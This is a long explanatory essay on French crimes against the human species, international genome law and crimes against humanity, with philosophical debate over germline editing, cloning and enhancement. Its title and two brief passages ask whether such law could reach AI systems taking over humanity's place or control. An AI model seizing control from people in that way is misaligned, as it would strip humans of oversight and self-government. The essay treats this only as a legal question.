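# Crimes against the human species and genetic-integrity law, and whether they reach AI displacement or posthuman succession

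## What it means for a law to protect humankind as such

Crimes against the human species are a category of offences that the French parliament added to the Penal Code in 2004. The two offences are organising the eugenic selection of persons and bringing about the birth of a cloned child. The category is part of genetic-integrity law, a small body of rules that restrict what anyone may do to the DNA that humans inherit. This body of law also includes UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome and Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights.

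These texts are unusual because they protect humankind as a collective as well as the persons who make it up. A breach of "the integrity of the human species", the phrase in the French Civil Code, need not have an identifiable victim, as a murder does. The rules were written with genetics laboratories and fertility clinics in mind, but their wording raises the question of whether any of them would apply to AI displacement or posthuman succession. In AI displacement, AI systems take over humanity's place or control, with or without human deaths. In posthuman succession, descendants or creations that are no longer biologically human replace the humans now alive.

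### Genomes, embryos and clones

A genome is the full set of an organism's DNA, and almost every cell of the body carries a copy. Somatic cells are ordinary body cells, such as blood, skin or liver cells. Germline cells are eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. For legal purposes, an early embryo counts as germline because some of its cells will later produce eggs or sperm. Only a change to the germline can pass to children and grandchildren. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) relied on this difference when it called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing only.

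Somatic editing already cures people. In 2025 doctors treated a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder by base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA and often works better than earlier CRISPR methods, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). Patients who receive somatic editing can still pass the faulty gene to their children, a limit that KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* treats as central to the present debate. Editing the embryo would also remove the fault from the family line.

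To edit an embryo, a researcher puts editing molecules into a fertilised egg or a very young embryo, so that the cells that grow from it carry the change. The researcher can study the edited embryo in the laboratory, but heritable genome modification that produces a child also requires a doctor to transfer the embryo to a uterus. Many countries draw their legal line at that transfer. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of 96 countries, found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Most of the 96 had no specific policy on laboratory work with such embryos, while 23 prohibited it and 11 explicitly allowed it. Japan's new law also draws the line at transfer, banning implantation but allowing basic research by scientists who submit a plan to the government and wait 60 days,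 as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* (2026).

Pressure on the line against heritable editing is growing. In 2026, geneticist Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported base editing of human embryos. Knoepfler (2026) responded in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* by calling for a temporary moratorium on heritable use. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, instead wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

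Reproductive cloning copies a genome instead of altering it. In the usual method, a technician replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from a donor's body cell. If the embryo develops to birth, the child has almost exactly the donor's DNA. The French Penal Code defines the crime by its purpose, whatever the method. That purpose is the birth of "a child genetically identical to another person, whether living or dead", in the translation that accompanies French Business Law's *Article L2163-1 of the French Public Health Code*.

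Embryo selection does not change DNA. The *Circulaire du 19 janvier 1995* (1995), an official commentary on France's first bioethics laws available from AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group, describes the procedure. After fertilisation outside the body, a laboratory takes one or two cells from a three-day-old embryo and examines their genes, and the parents and doctors then decide which embryo to implant. The circular gives cystic fibrosis as an early use. French law at the time allowed the test only exceptionally, for couples with a high probability of having a child with an incurable genetic disease, because legislators feared a slide into eugenics, the attempt to improve the genetic characteristics of the species. Selection is also technically limited, because parents can choose only among the genomes their embryos have.

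### How much force each kind of text has

A declaration is a statement of principle that commits the states adopting it politically and morally, but no court can convict anyone under it. In UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), for example, states proclaimed the human genome to be the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". Article 11 is firmer, stating that practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning, "shall not be permitted", but it leaves states and international organisations to identify those practices and take the necessary measures.

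Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention limits interventions on the human genome to prevention, diagnosis and therapy, and prohibits any intervention that aims to modify the genome of descendants. The Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* calls the Convention the only legally binding international instrument on human rights in biomedicine. The Convention imposes duties on the states that ratify it, rather than on individuals. If a scientist implants an edited embryo in one of those states, the state may breach its obligations, but the scientist can be imprisoned only under national law.

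The French crimes of eugenics and reproductive cloning each carry thirty years' imprisonment and a fine of 7.5 million euros, as AP-HP's *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004* (2005) explains. Under the legality principle, no one may be punished for an act that the law had not clearly made a crime when it was done. Drafters of criminal statutes therefore have to name acts, and cannot rely on phrases such as "heritage of humanity". Across the three texts, legal force decreases as scope widens. The French law imposes very heavy penalties for only two acts, while UNESCO's wording about heritage could cover almost anything but carries no penalty.

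### Each person, a group, or humankind

A legal text, binding or not, may protect each human being, human groups, or humankind as a whole. Article 16-3 of the French Civil Code, in Légifrance's *Code civil* (2011), protects each person's body. Nobody may interfere with it except for medical necessity or, exceptionally, for someone else's therapeutic benefit, and the person must normally consent. Article 16-4 protects the species: "No one may harm the integrity of the human species", as translated in French Business Law's *Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code*. The best-known protection for groups is the Genocide Convention of 1948, which covers national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. Article 10 of UNESCO's declaration also covers groups, providing that research on the genome should not prevail over the rights and dignity of individuals or, where applicable, "of groups of people".

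The word "humanity" blurs these levels. Lochak (2019) points out in *Pénaliser les violations des droits de l'homme ?*, a study of how criminal law came to protect human rights, that the word refers both to what is human in each person, their dignity, and to all the people who inhabit the planet, collectively. Crimes against humanity, such as murder or enslavement in a widespread attack on civilians, draw on both meanings. "Humankind as a whole" is also ambiguous. Article 12 of UNESCO's declaration uses the phrase when it says that research should seek to improve the health of individuals and of humankind, but the health of humankind could simply be everybody's health added together. A better test than the wording is whether someone could break the rule without wronging any particular person or group.

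Suppose a man and a woman both have the same recessive genetic disease, so all their embryos will have it and embryo selection cannot help them. They ask a clinic to correct the gene in an embryo, and they want the correction to be inherited so that the disease disappears from their family. The edit works as planned. Their daughter grows up healthy, is glad of what her parents did, and later has healthy children.

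It is hard to find anyone here with a complaint. The parents asked for the procedure. The daughter escaped a disease and suffered no damage, so she has nothing to claim under the right to reparation in Article 8 of UNESCO's declaration. Article 16-3 of the Civil Code may not cover embryos, but its reasoning would favour the parents, since it accepts medical necessity and allows treatment of patients who cannot consent. Some people who live with the same disease may feel devalued by such a birth, but one family's private decision is very different from an attack on a group.

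Article 16-4 still prohibits the procedure, because it bars any transformation of genetic characteristics that aims to modify a person's descendants. Its only reservation is for research into disease, so neither consent nor a good result makes the procedure lawful. The couple cannot contract out of the prohibition, because Article 16-9 makes the whole chapter a matter of public policy.

French law also overrides consent to protect individuals, so the fact that they cannot waive the rule does not by itself show that it protects the species. The same chapter of the Civil Code voids surrogacy agreements and forbids paying people to take part in experiments. In 1994 the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, accepted limits on the freedom to dispose of one's own body in the name of human dignity. In those cases, the rule is meant to keep an identifiable person from exploitation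 or degradation. The edited daughter is not in that position, so if the ban protects anything in her case, it must be something she shares with everyone else.

A sceptic can reply that the ban still serves individuals, namely children in general, and that her good luck is irrelevant. *Genome-editing of babies to be banned in Japan under govt-proposed Bill* (The Star, 2026) mentions the concern that embryo editing could have unexpected effects on the children it produces. Legislators often answer risk with a flat rule, just as a speed limit applies even to drivers who hit nobody. The reply has real weight and may well explain why many people support such bans, but it fits the French text less well. A ban based on risk alone would lose its basis once the technique became safe, whereas Article 16-4 has no safety threshold and names the integrity of the species as what is at stake. So, whether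 or not the French legislator had a good reason to write it this way, the protection of humankind in the text does not reduce to the protection of each human being.

### Main dates

- 1994: France's parliament writes the integrity of the human species into the Civil Code, alongside the primacy of the person, in the law that AP-HP's *Loi n° 94-653 du 29 juillet 1994* (1994) summarises.
- 1997: UNESCO adopts its declaration on the human genome, and the Council of Europe opens the Oviedo Convention for signature.
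- 2004: France creates the category of crimes against the human species.
- 2018: He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announces on 26 November that his team has helped a Chinese couple have gene-edited babies, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* recounts.
- 2021: China makes it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, France revises its bioethics law, and the Council of Europe's bioethics committee decides against amending Article 13.
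- 2022: The committee's successor clarifies how Article 13 applies to research and what "preventive, diagnostic and therapeutic" mean in it.
- 2026: Japan's parliament bans the implantation of genome-edited embryos on 17 July, with up to ten years in prison for offenders, and France prepares another revision of its bioethics law.

The French revision could soon change the wording of the main criminal texts. France has passed a series of bioethics laws since 1994, and *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2026), by OPECST, the French parliament's office for science and technology, reviews how the latest one has worked. The national ethics committee (CCNE) ran a public consultation and presented the results on 7 July in *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026). Thirty citizens, chosen by lot from volunteers, gave a separate opinion as the Comité citoyen des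 États généraux de la bioéthique (2026).

### The decisions behind such a law

Anyone drafting a law of this kind has to make the following decisions, and anyone interpreting or judging one has to work out how its drafters made them.

1. What is the protected interest, the good that the law exists to defend? It could be the human species as a biological kind, or humanity as a moral and political community.
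2. What reason justifies protecting it, if no individual has suffered harm?
3. Which instrument should carry the rule: a declaration, a treaty, a national crime or an international one?
4. Which acts should it prohibit, and how precisely must it describe them?
5. Which beings fall on the human side of the line? Organisms that mix human and animal cells raise the problem already, as do laboratory structures that imitate embryos.
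6. Who enforces the rule, and what happens when someone breaks it in secret or in another country?

The interest a law protects also determines how far it reaches beyond the clinic. If that interest is inherited DNA, a court could apply the law to posthuman succession through edited embryos. It would have much more trouble applying it to uploads, which are hypothetical computer emulations of particular people's brains, or to an AI system that took control of a society without altering anyone's DNA. A law that protected "humanity" might cover those events, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that such a broad word had clearly made them crimes before they happened.

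## Choosing what to protect: humanity or the human species

International law already punished crimes against humanity when human cloning began to look possible, and campaigners in France wanted cloning added to the list. Parliament instead created a separate category of crimes whose protected interest is the human species. Whether that was the better choice depends on what a prosecutor must prove for a crime against humanity, and on what "humanity" means in that offence.

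### From Nuremberg to Rome

The phrase "crimes against humanity" was in use before it named a legal offence. In May 1915, France, Britain and Russia denounced the Ottoman massacres of Armenians as "crimes against humanity and civilisation" (Bussy 2013, *Le crime contre l'humanité, une étude critique*). A 1919 proposal to try the perpetrators failed. The United States had objected that the "laws of humanity" had no specific content, according to David Luban's *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* (2004).

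The Allies gave "crimes against humanity" a legal definition in August 1945, in Article 6(c) of the Nuremberg Charter, which governed the trial of the main Nazi leaders. It listed murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and "other inhumane acts" against any civilian population, and persecution on political, racial or religious grounds. Luban explains that the existing law of war crimes protected only foreign civilians, but the Nazis had also murdered Jews who were their own nationals. Article 6(c) therefore applied even where national law allowed the acts.

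The new crime still depended on war. The acts had to be connected to another crime within the tribunal's jurisdiction, such as a war of aggression, and the judges concluded that they had no jurisdiction over pre-war persecution. The French judge Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, who had little faith in the new crime, noted with satisfaction that it had "volatilised" during the trial. *Vers une communauté de valeurs*, the jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty's summary of her course at the Collège de France, describes how the link to war was later removed. An Allied law for occupied Germany dropped it in December 1945. The statute of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia again required an armed conflict, but the 1998 Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not.

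Under Article 7 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to prove four elements:

1. The accused committed a listed act. The list is longer than at Nuremberg and now includes torture, rape, forced pregnancy, enforced sterilisation, enforced disappearance and apartheid. It ends with other inhumane acts of a similar character that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to body or health.
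2. The act formed part of a widespread or systematic attack. "Widespread" refers to scale and "systematic" to planning.
3. The attack had a civilian population as its target. The article defines such an attack as the repeated commission of listed acts in pursuit of a policy of a state or organisation.
4. The accused knew of the attack.

Bussy points out that the "or" in the second element would, on its own, cover a massacre with no plan behind it, but that the definition of an attack still requires a policy. A murderer who acts alone does not commit this crime, however many people he kills, but a soldier who shoots one villager can, if he knows that the killing is part of a wider attack.

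### Two meanings of "humanity"

Luban uses the terms humanness and humankind for the two meanings of "humanity" that Lochak distinguishes. Humanness, the quality of being human, is the value that a crime against humanity damages, just as a war of aggression damages peace. Humankind is the party with an interest in punishing the crime, like "the People" in the title of an American criminal case.

An act can offend against the human race as a whole without offending against an individual's humanity, or the reverse. Luban's examples are serious environmental destruction, which may concern everybody on Earth although the thing destroyed is not human, and a sadistic murder, which may degrade its victim without involving the interests of the whole human race. In his view, crimes against humanity offend against both.

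Delmas-Marty finds the same two ideas, humanity as value and humanity as victim, in the Yugoslavia tribunal's first conviction, the Erdemović case of 1996. The judges reasoned that a crime against humanity attacks humanity through the individual, and that it differs from other crimes because humanity is the victim. She considers this reasoning both rich and ambiguous. She also complains that successive statutes have added acts to the list without stating the criteria that make an act inhuman.

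Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing criterion. Hannah Arendt reported on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She argued that genocide attacks human diversity, without which the words "mankind" and "humanity" would be meaningless. Using "humanity" in its collective sense, she also argued that a Jewish court could rightly judge Eichmann for what he did to Jews, but that a crime against humanity called for an international tribunal.

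Luban thinks Arendt's "diversity" conflates differences between groups with differences between individuals, and that a theory based on groups neglects the value of a person apart from any group. He argues instead that humans are political animals who have to live in groups, and that groups need organised power, which can always be used against the people it is supposed to protect. Crimes against humanity are the extreme case, in which a government or government-like organisation attacks civilians under its control because of the group they belong to. He concludes that every person has an interest in stopping such crimes, so any properly constituted court may try them, provided it is fair.

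Larry May, another American philosopher, reached a partly similar position in *Crimes Against Humanity: A Normative Account* (2005). He held that international prosecution requires a harm that extends beyond the victim to the international community. Normally, this means that the perpetrator chose the victim for belonging to a group, or that a state or similar body took part. He argued that treating someone as an interchangeable member of a group ignores their individuality, and that all human beings have an interest in not being treated that way.

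Of these theories, Arendt's leaves the most room for treating cloning as a crime against humanity, since someone who mass-produced identical people would arguably reduce human diversity. Luban's and May's leave very little. In a brief discussion, Luban accepts that if genetic uniqueness were a defining aspect of humanity, cloning would be a crime against humanity in one sense of the words, but he says it is "plainly" not among the crimes that international law defines.

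### Why cloning and editing fit badly

Suppose a couple's daughter dies and they ask a private clinic to clone her. A doctor creates an embryo from one of the girl's cells and transfers it to the mother, who gives birth to a healthy child. The doctor faces thirty years in prison in France, but a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could not open a case.

No listed act fits. "Other inhumane acts" comes closest, but the prosecutor would have to show that the doctor intentionally caused great suffering or serious injury, when he was trying to produce a healthy baby. The clinic is also not pursuing a policy of harming civilians, so there is no attack for the doctor to know about.

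It is also unclear who the victim would be. The mother agreed to everything. The new daughter might have a grievance, but she would not have had a better life if the doctor had refused to clone her sister, because she would never have lived. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. She may still suffer if her parents expect her to become the sister who died, and one can think it wrong to create a child for that purpose. But it is difficult to describe the wrong as an attack on her.

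Editing raises the non-identity problem less sharply. The embryo usually exists before a doctor alters it, so a failed edit can injure a child who would have been born anyway. That child has a complaint against the doctor of a kind that the law on medical negligence and bodily injury already handles, but the clinic's mistake is not an attack on a population.

Scale alone would not change the result. A company could clone ten thousand children for willing parents, following a detailed plan, and the prosecutor would still have no listed act to charge. The prosecutor could charge imprisonment, torture and, depending on the government's purpose, forced pregnancy if a government forced women from a conquered region to carry cloned embryos. But those charges would be just as strong if the embryos were not cloned, because they concern what the government did to the women.

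Of the two acts in the French category, eugenics is closer to crimes against humanity, but only some forms of it overlap with them. A government that sterilises people by force to stop them passing on a disease commits an act listed in Article 7. If it does so as a policy against part of the population, the other elements of the crime may well be met too. Article 7 does not cover eugenic selection to which everyone consents, such as a programme in which parents agree to discard embryos with certain genes.

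### The French choice of 2003 and 2004

In December 2002 the Raelians, a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned child. In *Question écrite n° 10281*, a written question to the health minister, the deputy Édouard Leveau noted that they had offered no scientific or medical proof. The claim still alarmed politicians, because parliament was already revising the bioethics law.

In *Question écrite n° 10620*, Jean-Pierre Brard (2003), who sat with the Communist group, asked the foreign minister on 20 January 2003 whether France would propose amending Article 7 of the Rome Statute to make reproductive cloning a crime against humanity. To support the change, he cited Professor Israël Nisand, a gynaecologist, who had argued that respect for human dignity required this classification, with trial before an international criminal tribunal and no time limit on prosecution. The question lapsed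 in February without an answer.

In April, Brard asked the question again in almost the same words in *Question écrite n° 17056*, and this time the foreign ministry replied. On 16 June, it accepted that cloning attacked the human person and human dignity, which brought it close to a crime against humanity. But cloning was not a "massive and systematic attack against a population", which the ministry called a decisive feature of that crime. The ministry explained that the bioethics bill therefore created a new category of crime. The ICC could try cloning only if states amended the Rome Statute at a review conference, and the first could not meet before July 2009. That conference met in 2010 and defined the crime of aggression, but did not add cloning.

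The ministry reached the right result but stated the test too strictly. Article 7 requires an attack that is widespread *or* systematic, so an objection based on scale would be weaker against a small but carefully planned cloning programme. Two better objections hold at any scale: cloning is not a listed act, and parents who want a cloned child are not under attack. Brard knew that the treaty did not cover cloning, which is why he asked for an amendment. The ministry said little about whether states *should* extend the crime, beyond giving the procedure and the date.

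In May 2003, the health ministry gave a more ambitious reason for the new category. Replying to the deputy Robert Lecou in *Question écrite n° 10832*, it compared cloning to a crime against humanity because both touch the very foundations of human civilisation. It made this comparison even though cloning lacked the elements of a crime against humanity. The structure of the Penal Code reflects the same idea. As AP-HP notes, the 2004 law placed the species crimes in a new subtitle directly after the one on crimes against humanity. Both subtitles are in the book on offences against persons, which is a slightly odd place for a crime whose protected interest is a species.

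| | Crimes against humanity | Crimes against the human species |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, torture and similar acts | Organising the eugenic selection of persons; bringing about the birth of a cloned child |
| Victim | Members of a civilian population | No individual victim required |
| Context | A widespread or systematic attack | For eugenics, an organised practice; for cloning, a single act is enough |
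| Penalty for the basic offence | Life imprisonment | Thirty years' imprisonment and a fine of €7.5 million |
| Time limit for prosecution | None, since 1964 | Thirty years; for a cloned birth, counted from the child's majority |
| Jurisdiction | French courts; the ICC, under the conditions of its statute; other national courts with universal jurisdiction | French courts, but not the ICC |

Universal jurisdiction, in the last row, is the power of a state's courts to try a crime wherever it took place and whatever the nationality of those involved. Nisand's supporters would have gained an international court and unlimited time to prosecute, but they obtained neither. The penalty did rise while the bill was before parliament. In January 2003 the government proposed twenty years in prison, according to *France*, a short news report on the bill (Noisette, 2003).

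The time limit for prosecuting cloning suggests that legislators did have an individual in mind. The thirty years start when the child reaches majority, which makes most sense if the clone might one day complain. Xavier Bioy (2015), in *The Use of the Notion of Humanity in French Law*, likewise reads the ban as based on human dignity, mainly that of the clone.

The Senate's definition of the offence fits this reading too. The National Assembly had first defined cloning as asexual reproduction, which would have protected the way the species reproduces. Senators replaced this with the test of genetic identity now in the Penal Code. In its answer to Leveau, the health ministry explained that the new wording responded more directly to would-be cloners, who wanted to duplicate an individual more than to avoid sexual reproduction. So although the offence is called a crime against the species, it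 forbids making one person a copy of another.

Delmas-Marty objected to having two categories. She warned that France, by separating the species from humanity, risked dividing "hominisation" from "humanisation", roughly the biological making of humans from the moral and social process of becoming human. She proposed a single crime against humanity based on two principles. The principle of singularity would forbid exterminating people reduced to a racial, ethnic or genetic category, and manufacturing genetically identical beings. The principle of equal belonging to the human community would forbid discriminatory practices, creating "supermen" by eugenics and creating "submen" by crossing species.

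This has an advantage over the French category because it explains why cloning and eugenics belong in the same part of the law, whereas Bioy finds that the Code puts them together "without much coherence". But her proposal covers only conduct that is deliberate and either systematic or widespread, so it would not cover the doctor who cloned the dead girl. An earlier version from 1994, which Bussy quotes, had no such threshold and applied to any deliberate political, legal, medical or scientific practice. It would have covered the doctor, but it would also have made a single birth the same kind of crime as an extermination. French law avoids equating the two and still punishes the first act of cloning.

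Singularity is also a doubtful ground for punishing cloning. Identical twins share a genome, yet people still regard each twin as a unique person. A clone would seem to be one too, so copying her DNA would not destroy her singularity. The better argument is that her makers refused to respect her singularity by trying to produce someone who already existed. But this argument concerns their attitude to the child, which a court would find harder to prove than genetic identity.

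### The objection to "species", and a reply

Bioy's main criticism is that "species" is the wrong kind of concept for a law. Scientists disagree about whether species are real kinds or conventional groupings of organisms. Human populations also differ genetically, and new mutations keep appearing, so it is hard to say what state of the genome would count as intact. Bioy suspects that the word "species" lends scientific authority to a political choice.

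Even a perfect biological definition would leave the more serious difficulty, that classifying someone as *Homo sapiens* does not establish how they should be treated. Wolves and oak trees also belong to species, and nothing about their rights follows from that. Bioy thinks the phrase "human family", used in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is closer to what the law should protect.

The philosopher Alain Renaut, whom Bussy discusses, also worries about defining humanity as a biological kind. In his account, crimes against humanity begin when persecutors reduce individuals to members of a group and treat that group as having a fixed nature. Lawyers who divide up humanity as zoologists divide up the animal kingdom come uncomfortably close to the persecutors' thinking. Renaut instead defines humanity by the capacity to think, judge and act for oneself. An obvious problem is that newborn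 babies and people with severe dementia lack this capacity or have it only in part, and they are among those who most need protection.

The reply on behalf of the species starts from human rights, which people have simply because they are human, with no test of intelligence or merit. These rights therefore presuppose something that all humans share. The first article of UNESCO's declaration on the genome states that the genome underlies the unity of the human family and the recognition of its members' dignity. In 1994, as Bioy recounts, the Conseil constitutionnel similarly linked the protection of the species' integrity to the dignity of the person. A society that bred some people to be superior and others to serve them might soon stop believing in equal rights. On this view, a law that protects humans' common biology also protects a condition on which their rights depend.

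The reply argues persuasively that rights require a shared status, but nobody needs an unmodified genome to hold that status. Bioy observes that the law has traditionally recognised a human being by birth from a woman, and never by the genome. A child with one corrected gene meets that test like any other child. If other people refused to accept her as an equal, the fault would be theirs, and the law has ways to deal with it. Lochak records that France has prohibited discrimination based on genetic characteristics since 2002.

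A legislator who accepts the reply therefore has a strong reason to prohibit breeding unequal classes of people, but only a weak reason to prohibit a medical correction that leaves the child everyone's equal. "Humanity" would describe this interest in equality better than "species", though the legality principle would still require the law to name the acts it punishes.

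## Testing the reasons for protecting the species

A legislator who wants to protect equality still has to show that changing inherited DNA would threaten it. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four main arguments for protecting humankind from such changes. Genetic design might deprive children of equal standing, damage the human nature on which rights depend, create a new species and so lead to slavery or genocide, or breach a duty to keep humanity in existence. What the law should prohibit depends partly on which argument the legislator accepts. The concern for children's standing allows treatment of serious disease, whereas the lawyers who warn of genocide want to ban every deliberate inheritable change.

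### Authors of their own lives

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) in opposition to liberal eugenics, a system in which parents may choose genetic enhancements for their children but the state may not impose any. Fenton (2006), in *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, describes the version that the philosopher Nicholas Agar defended. The state helps parents to act on their own idea of a good life, and possible harm to the child limits what they may choose. Habermas therefore needed an argument that would apply even if nobody was coerced:

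1. People can live together as free and equal persons only if each can regard herself as the author of her own life, and if nobody depends irreversibly on another person's decisions.
2. She can regard her life as her own partly because no other person designed the genes with which she began it.
3. Parents who choose a child's traits to suit their own preferences make an irreversible decision about those genes, and they cannot assume that she would agree.
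4. She may therefore be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her.
5. Conclusion: society should not let parents enhance their children genetically. It may let them prevent severe disease, because they can reasonably assume that the child would consent.

Suppose two parents edit an embryo to give their daughter a talent for mathematics, but she wants to be a musician. If they had only pushed her through years of extra lessons, she could argue with them, work out why they did it and free herself from their expectations. She cannot undo a genetic edit that way. She can also never change places with her parents, because she cannot choose their genes.

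Habermas thinks the design harms the daughter's understanding of herself, which she needs in order to take part in a community of equals. He does not claim that her parents violate her rights, because he thinks an early embryo is not yet a person with full rights, and once she is born nobody need treat her worse than anyone else. He calls the wider subject "species ethics", meaning humans' shared understanding of themselves as members of one species, including whether they still want to live as beings who owe each other equal respect. He extends the argument from one girl to humankind because he thinks that if design became normal, people in general might stop regarding one another as equals by birth.

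The most obvious objection is that parents already shape their children in lasting ways. A girl whose parents drilled her at tennis from the age of four cannot get her childhood back. Habermas replies that if such training really is irreversible, it is open to the same criticism and so cannot excuse genetic design. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the case for a criminal law. Few people would imprison parents for drilling a child at tennis, and if the two wrongs are of the same kind, a legislator has to explain why only genetic design deserves a heavy sentence.

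Fenton objects that inequality between parent and child is nothing new. People differ greatly in power, and human rights exist to give them equal standing in spite of it. A modified child who can reject what her makers wanted can also address them as an equal. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas why her moral status should depend on whether her genes came from chance or from a designer. He answered that other people might well accept her as an equal, but that she might not be able to see herself as one.

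The argument therefore depends on a prediction about how designed people will feel, and the nearest evidence counts against that prediction. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) recalls that critics in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned they had been conceived in a test tube, and that the prediction proved entirely false. The comparison is imperfect because test-tube conception did not involve choosing a child's talents, but it is still a good reason not to treat the harm as established. Bostrom adds that a person with chosen genes has as much control over her life as one with random genes, and may have more if the chosen genes make her healthier or more capable.

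Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, reports John Harris's view that proper concern for future people obliges us to pursue enhancement. Buchanan (2009), in *Beyond Humanity?*, finds powerful reasons to pursue it and no objection strong enough to outweigh them. Habermas would reply that parents cannot know which traits will benefit a particular child. An excellent memory can harm someone who needs to forget, and high intelligence can bring envy or restless ambition. This is a fair warning about confident plans for other people's lives, but it does not show that ordinary memory is safer than good memory. It is also much less convincing for a trait such as resistance to infection, which would help in almost any life.

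Habermas concedes that once genetic design is possible, even an unmodified person can blame somebody for her genes, because her parents could have chosen differently. Relieving parents of that responsibility may be the best practical argument for a ban, although a daughter who wanted a better memory could then blame parliament instead.

Habermas's argument would probably permit the family's treatment in the opening section, in which doctors corrected a disease gene, although he prefers changes to body cells where possible. It would therefore support a narrower ban than Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code. The drafters of such a ban would have to separate preventing disease from enhancement, and Habermas admits that the boundary is not sharp. His objection also applies to cloning, because he thinks a clone loses an open future of her own by being modelled on someone whose life is already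 known.

### Rights and human nature

Fenton classes Habermas with writers who believe in a fixed human nature, which is only partly fair. Habermas denied that he objected to recombining the human genome as such. He accepted that his argument would lapse if a person could painlessly reverse the change, or had chosen it for herself. The description fits the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama better. His argument, as Bostrom and Fenton present it, is roughly this:

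1. All humans have equal rights because they share an essential quality that gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. Fukuyama calls it "Factor X".
2. Biotechnology could alter this quality, or produce people who lack it.
3. Equal rights would then have lost their basis.
4. Conclusion: governments should regulate biotechnology to protect human nature, and not only to make sure that treatments are safe and effective.

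Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, tried to explain how people can recognise a threat to human nature before they can define what is threatened. He thought widespread repugnance was evidence of a violation, and that anyone who dismissed it as timidity or superstition had to argue for that view. His main example was cloning. He also warned that technical mastery of human nature would end in a world like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, with people as satisfied and passive as cows.

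Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, shares some of Kass's worries but thinks his appeal to repugnance fails. Not long ago, many people felt the same repugnance at marriages between black and white Americans. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Goldin discusses, suggests that disgust evolved to keep people away from rotting food and disease, and that people can easily come to feel it toward unfamiliar groups. Repugnance can give a legislator a reason to examine a practice more closely, but someone still has to determine whether the practice is wrong.

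Fukuyama's argument is weak for a different reason. He does not say how anyone could identify Factor X. A court cannot decide whether a scientist has damaged a quality that nobody can identify, so a crime defined in those terms would violate the legality principle. Buchanan argues in *Human nature and enhancement* that talk of human nature obscures the debate more than it helps. On any plausible account, human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, and there is no reason to think that removing some of the bad would always endanger the good. People can tell the good from the bad because they have a conception of the good that does not come from human nature.

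Bostrom makes the same point by noting that human nature includes susceptibility to disease and a capacity for murder, rape and genocide. He is a leading defender of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, and he thinks even "posthumans" could have dignity. Dignity can mean a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect, or it can mean excellence of character. A being with a much longer life and greater intelligence could have both. The people of *Brave New World* lack the second kind, but Bostrom points out that their rulers stunted their minds on purpose. He regards them as less than human, so they are poor evidence of what enhancement would do.

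Fukuyama could reply that equal status is a political achievement and that new kinds of people might destroy it. If some citizens were visibly superior by design, others might begin to doubt that infants or people with mental disabilities deserve full rights. Bostrom answers that one group can gain moral status without another losing it. Western societies extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it from those who already had it. He is right that exclusion is not inevitable, but a society that has extended full status can also withdraw it. Fukuyama's remaining concern is a prediction about how people would behave, and it does not depend on Factor X.

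Goldin tries to defend the appeal to human nature by specifying what human nature includes. He borrows Nussbaum's "capabilities approach", which asks what people in many cultures have valued as part of a human life. Her provisional list includes thought, imagination, emotion, play, relationships with others and the power to plan one's own life. This gives a test that is more open to public scrutiny than repugnance. Prosthetic limbs and brain implants that treat loss of speech pass the test. Drugs that remove every unpleasant emotion fail it, as would joining many people's brains into a single collective mind.

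This is an improvement, but a legislator who followed Goldin would protect what people can do and feel, not their DNA. The test would allow a genetic correction that left all these capabilities intact and rule out a drug or an implant that destroyed them, even if it altered no genes. Goldin admits he cannot solve one problem. If technology changes people gradually, each generation may revise its idea of a human life to suit what it has become. By the end, nobody would think that anything had been lost, so the test works only for a society that applies it early.

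### The danger of slavery or genocide

George Annas, an American health lawyer, relied more on history than on the idea of an essential human quality. In *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths* (2000), he recalled how the Crusaders, the Spanish conquerors of the Americas and the Nazis treated their victims as less than human before killing them. He expected ordinary and genetically enhanced people to see each other in the same way. At that time he thought that cloning and genetic engineering did not fit comfortably among crimes against humanity. Two years later, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, described them as "crimes against humanity of a unique sort" and proposed a treaty to ban their use in starting a pregnancy. They reasoned as follows:

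1. If cloning and inheritable editing succeed, people will use them to produce "better" children.
2. A new species or subspecies of humans will emerge.
3. The new humans will probably regard the old ones as fit for slavery or slaughter, and the old ones may attack first out of fear.
4. Everyone would bear this risk, so no scientist or company has the right to impose it.
5. Conclusion: states should prohibit species-altering procedures, and only a body that represents everyone on the planet should be able to decide otherwise.

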